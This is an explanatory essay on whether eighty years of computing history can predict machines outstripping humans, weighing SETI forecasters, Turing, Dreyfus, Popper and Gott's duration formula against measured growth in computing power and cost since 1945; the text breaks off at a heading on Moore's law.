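# Whether the history of computers since the 1940s can predict what computers will achieve in the coming decades

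## The argument and the machines it starts from

A computer is a machine that carries out a list of instructions on numbers or other symbols. Engineers in Germany, Britain and the United States built the first ones in the 1940s, mostly for war work. Computers now translate between languages and beat every human at chess, and the fastest perform hundreds of trillions of times as many operations a second as the best machine of 1945. People have drawn conclusions from this history for almost as long as it has run. A common line of reasoning starts from three premises:

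1. Electronic computers have existed for only about eighty years.
2. In that time their speed has grown enormously, and they have come to do one thing after another that only people could do before.
3. Nothing in the record shows this progress coming to an end.

From these, some writers conclude that nobody knows the limits of what machines can do. Call that conclusion A. Others go further, with two more premises that they often leave unspoken:

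4. Progress will continue for some decades at roughly its past pace.
5. At that pace, a few decades are enough to carry machines past human ability.

That gives conclusion B: computers will outstrip humans within decades. (A version that speaks of "seven decades" of computers, counting from 1945, dates from about 2015. The figure is now a little over eight.)

A and B often appear together, but A is a claim about the state of human knowledge, with no date attached, while B is a forecast with a deadline. Someone can accept A and expect the overtaking to take five hundred years, or never to happen. Someone else can accept B and reject A, on the ground that physics fixes the limits quite precisely and far above human level. The two claims are even slightly in tension, because anyone who is sure of B must be sure that the limits lie above human level, which is already some knowledge of the limits.

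"Outstrip" also needs a narrower definition, because the American machine of 1945 already outstripped every human at addition. For B to be a forecast, it has to refer to something like superintelligence, which the philosopher Susan Schneider describes in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* (2015) as intelligence that outperforms humans in every domain, including social intelligence. The "limits" in A are practical limits on the tasks that machines will ever manage. Mathematicians had settled some of the theoretical limits before the first electronic computer ran.

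### Who argues this way

The argument has no single author. Live Science quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Much of the argument's recent circulation comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, reasons from the human timetable about what sort of creature would send an alien signal. Wall's *Electronic E.T.* reports the dates from one of Shostak's talks: radio around 1900, the computer in 1945, and true artificial intelligence (AI) not too far off. Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots* quotes him as saying that a civilisation with radio is within fifty years of computers, and then probably "only another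 fifty to a hundred years from inventing AI". Counted from 1945, that puts AI between 1995 and 2045. He thinks machines then design better machines, and that any signal we pick up most likely comes from one of them.

Shostak's predicted dates have varied. In *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), he inferred from the growth of computer power that "even consumer-grade computers will have the processing power of a human brain" by 2040. He added that within five years of matching one human's intellect, a machine would have a successor cleverer than all humanity. The same year he told BBC News, in a remark reprinted by Marketplace (2010), that we would probably invent thinking machines "in this century". In the later talk that Wall covered, he claimed that cheap devices already had more computing power than a brain, yet told the audience "it doesn't matter" whether AI arrives in 2100, 2150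 or 2250.

Shostak is right for his purpose. He assumes in Motherboard that an average civilisation uses radio for 10,000 years. If ours builds thinking machines in 2250, it will have used radio for 350 years before then, or 3.5 per cent of that span, so the typical sender would still be a machine. Conclusion B doesn't allow for such a delay, so it could be wrong by two centuries even if Shostak is right about the aliens.

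Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*, about another Shostak talk, comes closest in this literature to a full statement of B. It uses the first computer, in 1945, to gauge how fast machines are advancing, and estimates that they will overtake humanity in 20 to 50 years. The magazine credits that estimate to AI researchers without naming any, and Shostak called his talk "very speculative".

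Schneider makes a similar argument, which she calls the "short window observation". Motherboard explains this as the idea that a society that has learned to transmit radio is probably only a short step from upgrading its own biology. In UConn Today she supports the idea with the hardware trend, saying that computer speed "seems to be doubling every year or so" and that AI "could eventually be smarter than us". The rate of doubling isn't enough to work out when AI might become smarter than us, and she gives no date there.

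She is more explicit in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay that first appeared in 2016. She writes that the passage from biological to machine intelligence may take only a few hundred years, judging by humanity, "the only example we have". She also thinks machines have "almost unlimited room for improvement", partly because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the transistors in a processor switch billions of times. Yet she calls it hubris to claim that we can foresee the computing abilities of a civilisation millions of years ahead of ours, which is the broadest form of conclusion A. This seems inconsistent with "almost unlimited", which is itself a claim about where the limits are. Schneider names the physicist Paul Davies and the historian of astronomy Steven Dick among those who share her view, and the summary of her chapter *Alien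 minds* (2015) cites papers going back to 2006.

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who is also on her list, keeps A and B more separate than the others do. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that experts differ over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel", and that the cautious expect the change to take centuries rather than decades. So he agrees with B about the outcome but leaves its deadline open. His article of the same year, *How soon will robots take over the world?*, comes close to pure A. He argues that because smartphones would have seemed magic twenty years earlier, anyone looking several decades ahead must stay open to breakthroughs that now look like science fiction. He also calls scientists "rotten forecasters", which is consistent with his not naming a year.

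Rees may overstate the agreement about direction, since Smithsonian magazine mentions scientists who hold that machines can become only as smart as their designers. Rees supports his view by arguing that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of brains but don't constrain silicon. Silicon does lack those particular limits, but it might have others.

Max Roser, the founder of the research site Our World in Data, argues from the history of computing. In *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), published on the site, he starts by noting that the first digital computers are only about eight decades old. He then charts AI systems passing human scores on tests of skills such as handwriting recognition and language understanding, and reports "no signs that these trends are hitting any limits anytime soon". He is more guarded in his endnotes. He concedes in one that the curves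 depend partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. In another, he expects the growth in computation used for training AI to fall back to its older, slower pace at some point, most probably in the early 2030s. For a date, he relies on a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which is based not only on the computing trend but also on an estimate of what the human brain does.

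Roser also said in 2022 that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts, which they now do routinely. Episodes like this make A attractive.

### The first machines

These arguments start from 1945 for convenience, though other starting points are possible. Before the war, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by hand. Predicting an eclipse from the laws of motion required such people, and the Harvard Observatory employed a group of women for this kind of work. *The Origins of Computing* describes a dark age of digital machinery after the failure of Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor who had planned a mechanical calculator that would follow instructions.

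Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, finished the Z3 in Berlin in 1941. He built it from more than 2,000 telephone relays, which are switches that an electromagnet physically moves. The machine was therefore not electronic, and a single addition took most of a second. It read its instructions from holes punched in strips of film. Aircraft researchers used it for calculations on wing flutter.

Colossus was electronic and far faster, but it did one kind of job rather than general calculation. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, built it for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. It first ran in late 1943 and entered service early in 1944. An intercepted message on paper tape passed a light sensor at 5,000 characters a second while vacuum tubes counted how often the letters fitted a given pattern. The counts helped the codebreakers find the settings of the Lorenz machine, which enciphered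 messages of the German high command. Operators could vary the test with switches and plugs.

John Mauchly and Presper Eckert at the University of Pennsylvania designed ENIAC for the United States Army, which needed firing tables for aiming guns. They completed it in 1945, too late for the war, and its first substantial calculation was for a study of whether a hydrogen bomb could work. ENIAC, which the press called a "Giant Brain", had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and drew 150 kilowatts. It could do about 5,000 additions or 385 multiplications a second, and it could take a different path depending on whether a result was positive or negative.

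Working out how to put a new problem on ENIAC usually took weeks, and setting the switches and cables could then take days. Doubling the machine's speed would have shortened the calculation but not this preparation.

Frederic Williams, Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill built the fourth machine, the Baby, at the University of Manchester to test a new kind of memory, which held digits as spots of electric charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. The memory had room for only 32 numbers of 32 binary digits each. On 21 June 1948 the Baby ran a program of 17 instructions to find the largest factor of 262,144 other than 262,144 itself. The run took 52 minutes and about 3.5 million operations, or roughly 1,100 a second, well below ENIAC's rate of addition.

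### What the stored program changed

The Baby was slower than ENIAC but a bigger step. Operators programmed the original ENIAC by rewiring it. The Baby stored its instructions as numbers in the same memory as its data, then fetched them and carried them out one after another, so operators could give it a new job by entering new numbers. Storing instructions as numbers also meant that one program could write or alter another, though this took longer to prove useful. Programmers today write in something close to words and algebra, and a program turns that text into instructions.

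A computer of this kind has a property that computer scientists call universality. Given enough memory and time, it can run any program that any other digital computer can run. The Baby makes a good small example, because its circuits could not add. Its makers had wired in subtraction and a way of loading a number with its sign reversed. To add 5 and 3, a programmer had the machine do this:

1. Load 5 with its sign reversed, which gives −5.
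2. Subtract 3, which gives −8.
3. Store the −8 in memory.
4. Load it back with its sign reversed, which gives 8.

Four instructions do the job of the missing circuit. Longer programs can multiply and divide in the same way, and a much longer one can imitate another computer. It keeps a record of everything in the other machine's memory, looks up that machine's next instruction, and works out the result. A phone does this when it runs games from a 1980s console.

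The condition about memory and time matters a great deal. A language model (an AI program that produces text) with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. With unlimited memory, the Baby could in principle run this model. At its 1948 speed, it would take nearly six years per word if each operation took one instruction, and much longer in practice, because each operation would take many.

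Universality explains why people make this argument about computers and not about steam engines. A steam engine's design determines what it can do, whereas a computer's abilities depend on its programs, including those nobody has written yet, so inspecting the machine does not reveal everything it could eventually do. This is a reason to take A seriously. It supports B much less, because we cannot infer from it when those programs will be written. Universality also compares computers only with other computers, so it leaves open whether some program can do everything that a human mind does.

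### Computing power and capability

Computing power is the number of elementary operations a machine performs per second, usually measured in FLOP/s. Our World in Data explains that one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. ENIAC added ten-digit numbers with no floating decimal point, so any conversion of its speed to FLOP/s is rough.

For growth, the handiest measure is the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double:

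doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(end value ÷ start value)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. According to Roser, PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, took more than 5 million times as much computation to train as AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012. Ten years times ln 2 (0.693), divided by ln 5 million (15.4), gives a doubling time of 0.45 years, or a little over five months. Small differences in doubling time have large effects over decades. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in twenty years, while one that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold.

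Capability, meaning the tasks a machine can carry out and how well, is different from speed. The Baby's first program shows how a better method can improve performance without a faster machine. The program tried every number from 262,143 downwards and needed 131,072 trial divisions to reach the answer, which is also 131,072. Kilburn wanted a long run to test the memory. Had he started from the other end and divided by 2, the same machine would have needed only one trial division. That division would have been long, since the Baby divided by repeated subtraction, but the program would still have finished sooner.

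*Limits of Computing*, a set of teaching notes from Indiana University, criticises "naive thinkers" who extrapolated from memory and speed to machines that would out-think humans in 2020. According to the notes, what matters in a brain is its organisation, and whales have bigger brains than we do. The whale example shows that size is not enough, but size may still matter. Roser counts the computation used in training as one of three factors that drive the capability of present AI systems, along with algorithms and data. Premise 2 conflates speed with tasks, and premise 5 then depends on how much ability a given amount of extra computing power adds, which a chart of FLOP/s against years does not show.

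## What can be inferred from a single history of progress

Conclusion A, that nobody knows the limits of what machines can do, is enough to reject a claim that machines will never manage some task if the only reason given is that they haven't managed it so far.

The fact that nobody has shown that machines can't outstrip humans does nothing to show that they will. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that they will do so by 2060 at 5 per cent and another puts it at 95 per cent. Both can accept that nobody has shown it to be impossible, because that favours neither estimate. Logicians call the step from "nobody has shown that this is impossible" to "this will probably happen" an "argument from ignorance". The step from "nobody has shown that this will happen" to "it probably won't" is just as bad.

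People were already arguing about this in 1961 without answering each other's points. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reprints part of a panel discussion from that year. John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, had described what the AI programs of the day did badly. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied that Pierce's picture was "static" because Pierce was judging by current computers. Marvin Minsky, another founder, doubted that an IBM 704 (a 1950s mainframe) with more memory could be as intelligent as a man "in fairly broad areas", but he thought it possible. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" and complained that people like to talk about future things that one "cannot prove will not happen".

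McCarthy's reply is a fair defence of A, but Pierce was asking about B, and neither McCarthy nor Minsky gave him a date. Nobody has yet disproved Minsky's suggestion about the 704 or made a 704 do anything of the sort.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke stated as a law in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. One of his examples is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would make a practical machine for flying long distances. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all of which Newcomb knew about.

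Clarke chose cases in which the elderly scientist was wrong, so "very probably" is not a measured frequency. Elderly scientists have also said for well over a century that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, and they have been right so far. Clarke's law is most useful as a warning about impossibility claims that rest on a failure to imagine a method, rather than on a proof or a law of physics. Even if the law is entirely correct, it supports only the conclusion that something is possible, not that computers will achieve it.

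### Turing's warning about induction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing offered an explanation of why people underrate machines. He discussed objections of the form "machines will never be able to do X", where X could be having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, or doing something really new. He noted that people seldom support these statements, and suspected that they were relying on "scientific induction", which means generalising from observed cases. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, and each has one narrow purpose and is useless for even a slightly different one. The person then concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that.

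Turing thought that many of these limitations came from small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. The Manchester computer of 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits. So the observations were correct, but they were of machines with very little memory, which engineers could increase.

Turing made a related point about Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the evidence available to her. The Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that can originate things. Lovelace could not have learned this from the uses Babbage planned for it.

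Turing aimed the warning at pessimists, but he worded it generally. He wrote that the "works and customs of mankind" are not very suitable material for induction, and that reliable results require examining a very large part of space and time. Otherwise we may decide, as he said most English children do, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The growth of computing is also a work of mankind, and concluding from eighty years of it on one planet that machines will always go on improving repeats the children's mistake. I think the warning therefore counts against premise 4, the assumption that progress continues at its past pace, just as it counts against "machines will never do X".

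An optimist can reply that Turing named a cause of the old limitations, showed that engineers could remove it, and relied on universality for the rest. This argument didn't depend on a trend. He also offered a dated forecast, but labelled it as conjecture. An induction is safer when someone can explain why the pattern holds, so the optimist's case is stronger if they can explain why computing power grows and why ability grows with it. Premise 5 needs the second explanation, which is harder to supply.

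### Whether early success points towards the goal

Even a long run of successes may not lead where people hope. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) argues that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed, just as climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI since the 1960s, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first-step fallacy".

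Early AI research offered good examples of the fallacy. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, blamed it for the field's past troubles and said that researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a problem gets longer. Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every sequence of moves, with 30 choices at each move. It must check 900 sequences to look two moves ahead and about 590 trillion to look ten moves ahead. A machine a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further in the same time. Doing very well on a small puzzle therefore doesn't indicate whether such a program can solve a large one, and it may be hopeless at it.

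Chess differs from the previous example because progress did reach its target. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing meant understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour. Engineers eventually built a machine that beat the world champion, but it could only play chess.

The weak point in Dreyfus's argument is the comparison to climbing a hill. We know in advance that the climber will fail because no hill reaches the sky, but nobody has comparable knowledge that machines will fall short of human ability. Human brains already perform the tasks in question, so physics at least permits them. And when one method stops producing progress, researchers can try another. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the AI methods of that decade were largely correct,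 "in a way that seems quite impressive in hindsight". But he also points out that Dreyfus often called a task impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods.

The website The Bullshit Machines makes the same criticism of current forecasts about large language models. It rightly objects to the idea that recent progress makes greater progress "inevitable". But its list of failings that enthusiasts excuse begins with the models' inability to do mathematics, and that item is now badly out of date. Pointing out a first-step fallacy shows that success isn't guaranteed, but it isn't evidence that the next step will fail. A series of successes at tasks that sceptics had named in advance should somewhat raise our estimate of the chance of further success, though how much depends on how similar the remaining tasks are to the ones already done.

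Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had a more general reason to distrust forecasts like B. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

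The argument depends mainly on its second step. Predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. Popper claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If machines can't surpass humans without an idea that nobody has had yet, then nobody can say what that idea is, and it's hard to see how anyone could predict when someone will have it.

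The usual reply is that we can predict a rate without predicting the discoveries behind it. Chip makers planned for decades around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, before they knew how to make the later chips. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. His argument therefore does little to weaken forecasts of computing power, but it weakens forecasts of capability much more, unless the forecaster thinks existing methods are enough. McCarthy didn't think so in 1977. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. Such a wide range is roughly what one would expect from someone who thought AI depended on an undiscovered idea.

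### One history, and technologies that stopped

An insurer can estimate how long a forty-year-old will live because millions of people have already been forty. We can't forecast computing this way, because we have no records of how computers progressed in other civilisations after their first eighty years. We could compare computing with other technologies, but the answer would depend on which ones we chose, since steam engines, aircraft and electric lighting grew in very different ways. We also can't treat computing as a random draw from technologies in general, because we picked it for study due to how much it has grown.

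One way around this is to split the history into parts, such as memory, processors and storage, and test whether the early years of each would have predicted the later ones. These tests are useful, but the parts share customers, factories and components, so ten parts provide less information than ten independent histories would.

Airliner speed shows what can go wrong. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour. The Boeing 707 began carrying passengers in 1958 at about 960. That is 22 years for an increase of 2.9 times, which gives a doubling time of:

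22 × ln 2 ÷ ln(960 ÷ 330) ≈ 14 years

If this trend had continued from 1958 to 2026, airliners would now cruise at about 26,000 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The Boeing 787, a current long-distance airliner, cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour.

Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres an hour at cruising height. Concorde flew at twice that speed from 1976, but it burned a great deal of fuel for each passenger, and its noise kept it off most routes over land. Airlines retired it in 2003. Faster airliners were physically possible, but hardly anyone found them worth the cost. An engineer in 1958 had good reason, from aerodynamics, to expect trouble near the speed of sound, but could not have predicted it from a chart of airliner speeds up to that year.

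Premise 3, that nothing in the record shows progress coming to an end, is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. Many quantities that level off follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent, which no one would notice in real data. Yet a quantity that doubles every year at first would go from that point to half of its ceiling in under seven years.

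But airliners stopped getting faster only after they had left trains far behind. Levelling off would refute B only if it happened before machines outstripped humans, and we can't infer from aviation whether it will. A second reply is that engineers have already moved computing from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, and each change let them escape the limits of the last device. Aviation made such a change too, from propellers to jets, but jets faced the same air resistance. The reply therefore depends on whether computing's next technology shares a barrier with the current one.

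Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that forecasters usually predict too little progress. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he said this was partly because people extend the past along a straight line, although science and technology tend to grow exponentially. People also can't foresee sudden "mutations", so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. Both criticisms apply to many bad forecasts. But the aeroplane example supports his view a little less well, because airliner speed had already stopped rising when he wrote, five years after the 707 entered service.

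Gordon Bell, who led computer design at the Digital Equipment Corporation, tried to allow for both kinds of error. In a talk of the late 1990s, *The Folly of Prediction*, his first law was "Expect the Expected" and his second was "Expect the Unexpected". Magnetic-core memory, for instance, seemed certain to last through the 1970s until semiconductor memory replaced it. He also proposed that predictions stay valid for less time when there is less historical precedent. His example is the remark, probably apocryphal, that there was a world market for about five computers. Bell said that holding for about ten years was good for a prediction made with no history of computers to go on.

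Bell gave no formula for how much history a forecast needs, and his own record as a forecaster was mixed, but his figures show why a short history is a problem. Starting from a British computer of 1949 that performed 700 instructions a second, he got growth rates from 20 to 40 per cent a year, depending on which later machine he used as the second point. Over thirty years, 20 per cent growth multiplies speed by about 240, and 40 per cent multiplies it by about 24,000. He also noted that if the number of internet users kept doubling every year, it would pass the world's population around 2003. He knew this couldn't happen because he knew the size of the population, a fact from outside the trend.

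### How long a trend of known age should last

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed a formula for using a trend's age to forecast how much longer it will last. He had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, and Futility Closet's *The Copernicus Method* (2012) recounts his reasoning. Gott assumed that the moment of his visit wasn't special, so he had a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, when a quarter of its life was over, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott gave it a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years after his visit.

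For the growth of computing, which is about 80 years old, the same sum gives a 50 per cent chance that it lasts between 27 and 240 more years. There is a 25 per cent chance that it stops sooner and a 25 per cent chance that it goes on longer. The general version is:

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1 ÷ (1 + Y)

A further 20 years is a quarter of 80, so Y is 0.25 and the probability that growth continues that long is 80 per cent. For 50 years it is 62 per cent. These probabilities help B at most by supporting premise 4, because they concern how long growth continues, not whether that much growth is enough for machines to surpass human ability.

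The range also depends on which trend we choose. Moore's law dates from 1965, so it is about 61 years old and its range is 20 to 183 years. The rapid growth in computation for training AI since AlexNet in 2012 is about 14 years old, so its range is 5 to 42 years. Both trends, like the longer one since the 1940s, are reasonable descriptions of "the growth of computing".

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, showed that Gott's formula leads to unreasonable conclusions when applied to both individual things and their combinations. If play A has run for 30 weeks and play B for 10, the formula gives B a 50 per cent chance of still running in 10 weeks' time. The two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the formula gives the same chance that both will still be running then. These probabilities can be equal only if A is certain to be running whenever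 B is, and nobody should believe that merely because A opened first. Commenters on the article replied that the formula applies only to something about which we know nothing else, so we may not apply it to the plays and their combination at once. Weatherson answered that such a restricted rule would be useless, since we know something about almost everything.

Gott has tested the rule mostly with a wider, 95 per cent range, which runs from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times that duration. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports on 44 New York plays and musicals, of which 40 had closed by then, and the rule held for all 40. It also held for 94.55 per cent of the 313 world leaders in office in May 1993. The physicist Carlton Caves's first critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), notes that the range for the musical *Cats* ran from 100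 days to 415 years, and that anyone could have written down a similar range without a theory. The 50 per cent range is a harder test. Three of the five plays whose dates Gott lists fall inside it, which is about what the rule predicts, but five plays are far too few to settle whether the rule works.

Caves's main objection concerns the assumption itself. Caves (2008), in a follow-up with the same main title, accepts that if we come upon something at a random moment *without knowing its age*, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once we learn its age, the answer depends on how long we thought such things last. We should rule out every lifespan shorter than the present age and keep the remaining ones in their old proportions. Gott's formula comes out only if our initial weight for a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T². The chance of lasting at least to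 age t is then proportional to 1/t, and so the chance that something of age t survives to (1 + Y)t is:

[1 ÷ ((1 + Y)t)] ÷ [1 ÷ t] = 1 ÷ (1 + Y)

Those weights have no built-in timescale, so they apply in the same way to seconds and centuries. Caves thinks the formula is justified only in this case.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. Gott's rule gives each of those six a 50 per cent chance of living to twice its present age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 a dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before their ages had doubled. Gott's answer is that the rule works for a random dog, or for all 24 together, but that the oldest ones are special by definition. For the same reason, he wouldn't use it at a wedding, where the guests have come to see the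 marriage begin. But if the rule fails when we pick something out for its age, it is little help with computing, because computing's age is the only fact we are putting into the rule.

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend a weaker claim. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), they imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two of them, one that has been spouting for minutes and another for years. Most people would be more surprised if the old one stopped at that moment. So they argue that age can be some evidence of durability, though any real information about the process should override it. Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, rejects even this. They report his view that the link between age and future duration is an empirical matter, and that someone without data should collect some. Still, the geyser example makes complete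 agnosticism seem strange. Weatherson's view is closer to Sober's. He says in the discussion under his article that ignorance shouldn't determine a precise probability.

The dispute matters less for computing because, unlike the visitor to the geysers, we know some of the timescales. Bell estimated that a new generation of chips takes about three years to develop. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and spending on computers can't grow faster than the world economy forever. By Caves's condition, then, no one should rely on the range of 27 to 240 years as a forecast. He adds that watching how something develops is usually a better guide to its future than any formula based on its age, and we have eighty years of measurements for computers.

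## The measured growth of computing power since 1945

The quickest way to measure the growth of computing power is to compare ENIAC with the fastest machine on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. On the list of November 2026, as TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports, that machine is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. It performed 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s while solving a very large set of linear equations, the test that decides the ranking. ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second in 1945, so the sum is:

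1. 2.198 × 10^18 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 4.4 × 10^14, or 440 trillion.
2. ln(4.4 × 10^14) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 48.6 doublings.
3. 81 years ÷ 48.6 ≈ 1.67 years per doubling.

The doubling time is less sensitive to mistakes than the factor of 440 trillion, which treats an addition as a FLOP and ignores the machines' cost and electricity use. If that factor is a thousand times too small or too large, the true number of doublings differs by only ten, and the doubling time is still between 1.4 and 2.1 years.

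### Correcting the sum

A FLOP on LineShine is more work than one of ENIAC's ten-digit additions, because it adds or multiplies numbers of about sixteen digits with a movable decimal point. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus handled such differences by measuring computing power against a person with a pencil. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power.

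Nordhaus collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. No single test suits all of them, so he linked several. He measured devices up to about 1944 by the time they took to add, early computers by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers, and recent computers by their performance on standard sets of programs, including a chess program and a simulation of shallow water.

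Small errors could accumulate along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked its most recent end with a direct test. A colleague had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index, which is very close for a comparison across a century and a half. He warns that the figures from before 1945 are much less reliable.

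In these units, ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second equal 35,000, and its 385 multiplications a second equal about 31,000. For supercomputers, Nordhaus roughly converts one FLOP/s to 475 units, equivalent to about six five-digit multiplications a second. That gives LineShine about 10^21 units, or roughly 3 × 10^16 times ENIAC. This factor is about seventy times larger than before, but the doubling time falls only from 1.67 years to about 1.5.

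Correcting for electricity instead reduces the measured growth. ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts. LineShine draws about 281 times as much, or 42.2 megawatts according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). Dividing the original growth factor of 440 trillion by 281 leaves a factor of 1.6 trillion for each unit of electricity, which is about 40 doublings, or one every two years.

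Nordhaus estimated the cost of a million standard computations at 2006 prices, including the purchase of the machine and its running costs. Doing them by hand took 278 hours and cost $458. They cost $25.70 on the median device of the 1940s and about $0.00000000014 on the median device of 2000–06. An inflation-adjusted dollar therefore bought about 190 billion times as much computation in 2000–06 as in the 1940s, which is 37 doublings. Between the midpoints of the two periods, 1945 and 2003, that is one doubling every 1.5 to 1.6 years.

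Official statistics show computer prices falling much more slowly. The United States government's index for computers and peripherals implies that their real price halved every three to four years from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computation halved about every 1.4 years. Part of the difference arises because a computer also contains parts such as disks, ports and a case, which don't get cheaper as fast as computation does. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of one Dell desktop. Nordhaus's series is the better measure of computing power, but households and laboratories have to buy the whole machine.

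These calculations all give an average doubling time of one and a half to two years, but the rate varied a lot over the long period they cover.

### One curve, several kinds of device

The cost of computing has fallen at a roughly constant percentage rate since 1945, through several very different kinds of device. In Nordhaus's sample, relay machines run from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, machines built from separate transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, from 1971. Each kind overlapped with its successor, so the decline continued when the older one reached the end of its usefulness.

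In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) measured how many computations computers could do per kilowatt-hour. They took Nordhaus's speeds, added some newer machines, and divided the number of computations each computer could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. During the vacuum-tube era, from 1946 to 1958, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.35 years, because engineers made the tubes smaller and ran them on lower currents. Transistor computers then came to market in large numbers, and between 1959 and 1961 the most efficient machines on sale did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Progress slowed again while engineers worked with separate transistors. Over the whole period from 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour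 doubled every 1.57 years on average.

The line for cost is less straight than it looks, too. Nordhaus fitted a separate trend to each decade, and his rates convert to these doubling times for computation per dollar:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

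A dollar bought about nine times as much computation in 1985 as in 1975, and about 1,700 times as much in 1995 as in 1985. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slower growth in the first decade. Someone looking only at the trend in 1985 would not have expected such fast growth over the next ten years.

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell by only 0.6 per cent a year up to 1945, a decline that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The best machines of that time were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. A statistical test places the break in the trend in 1944, although the years on either side are also possible. Exponential growth in computing power therefore does not extend back through the age of mechanical calculators. The evidence for fast growth in every decade since 1945 is much stronger than the evidence for any constant rate.

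### Moore's law

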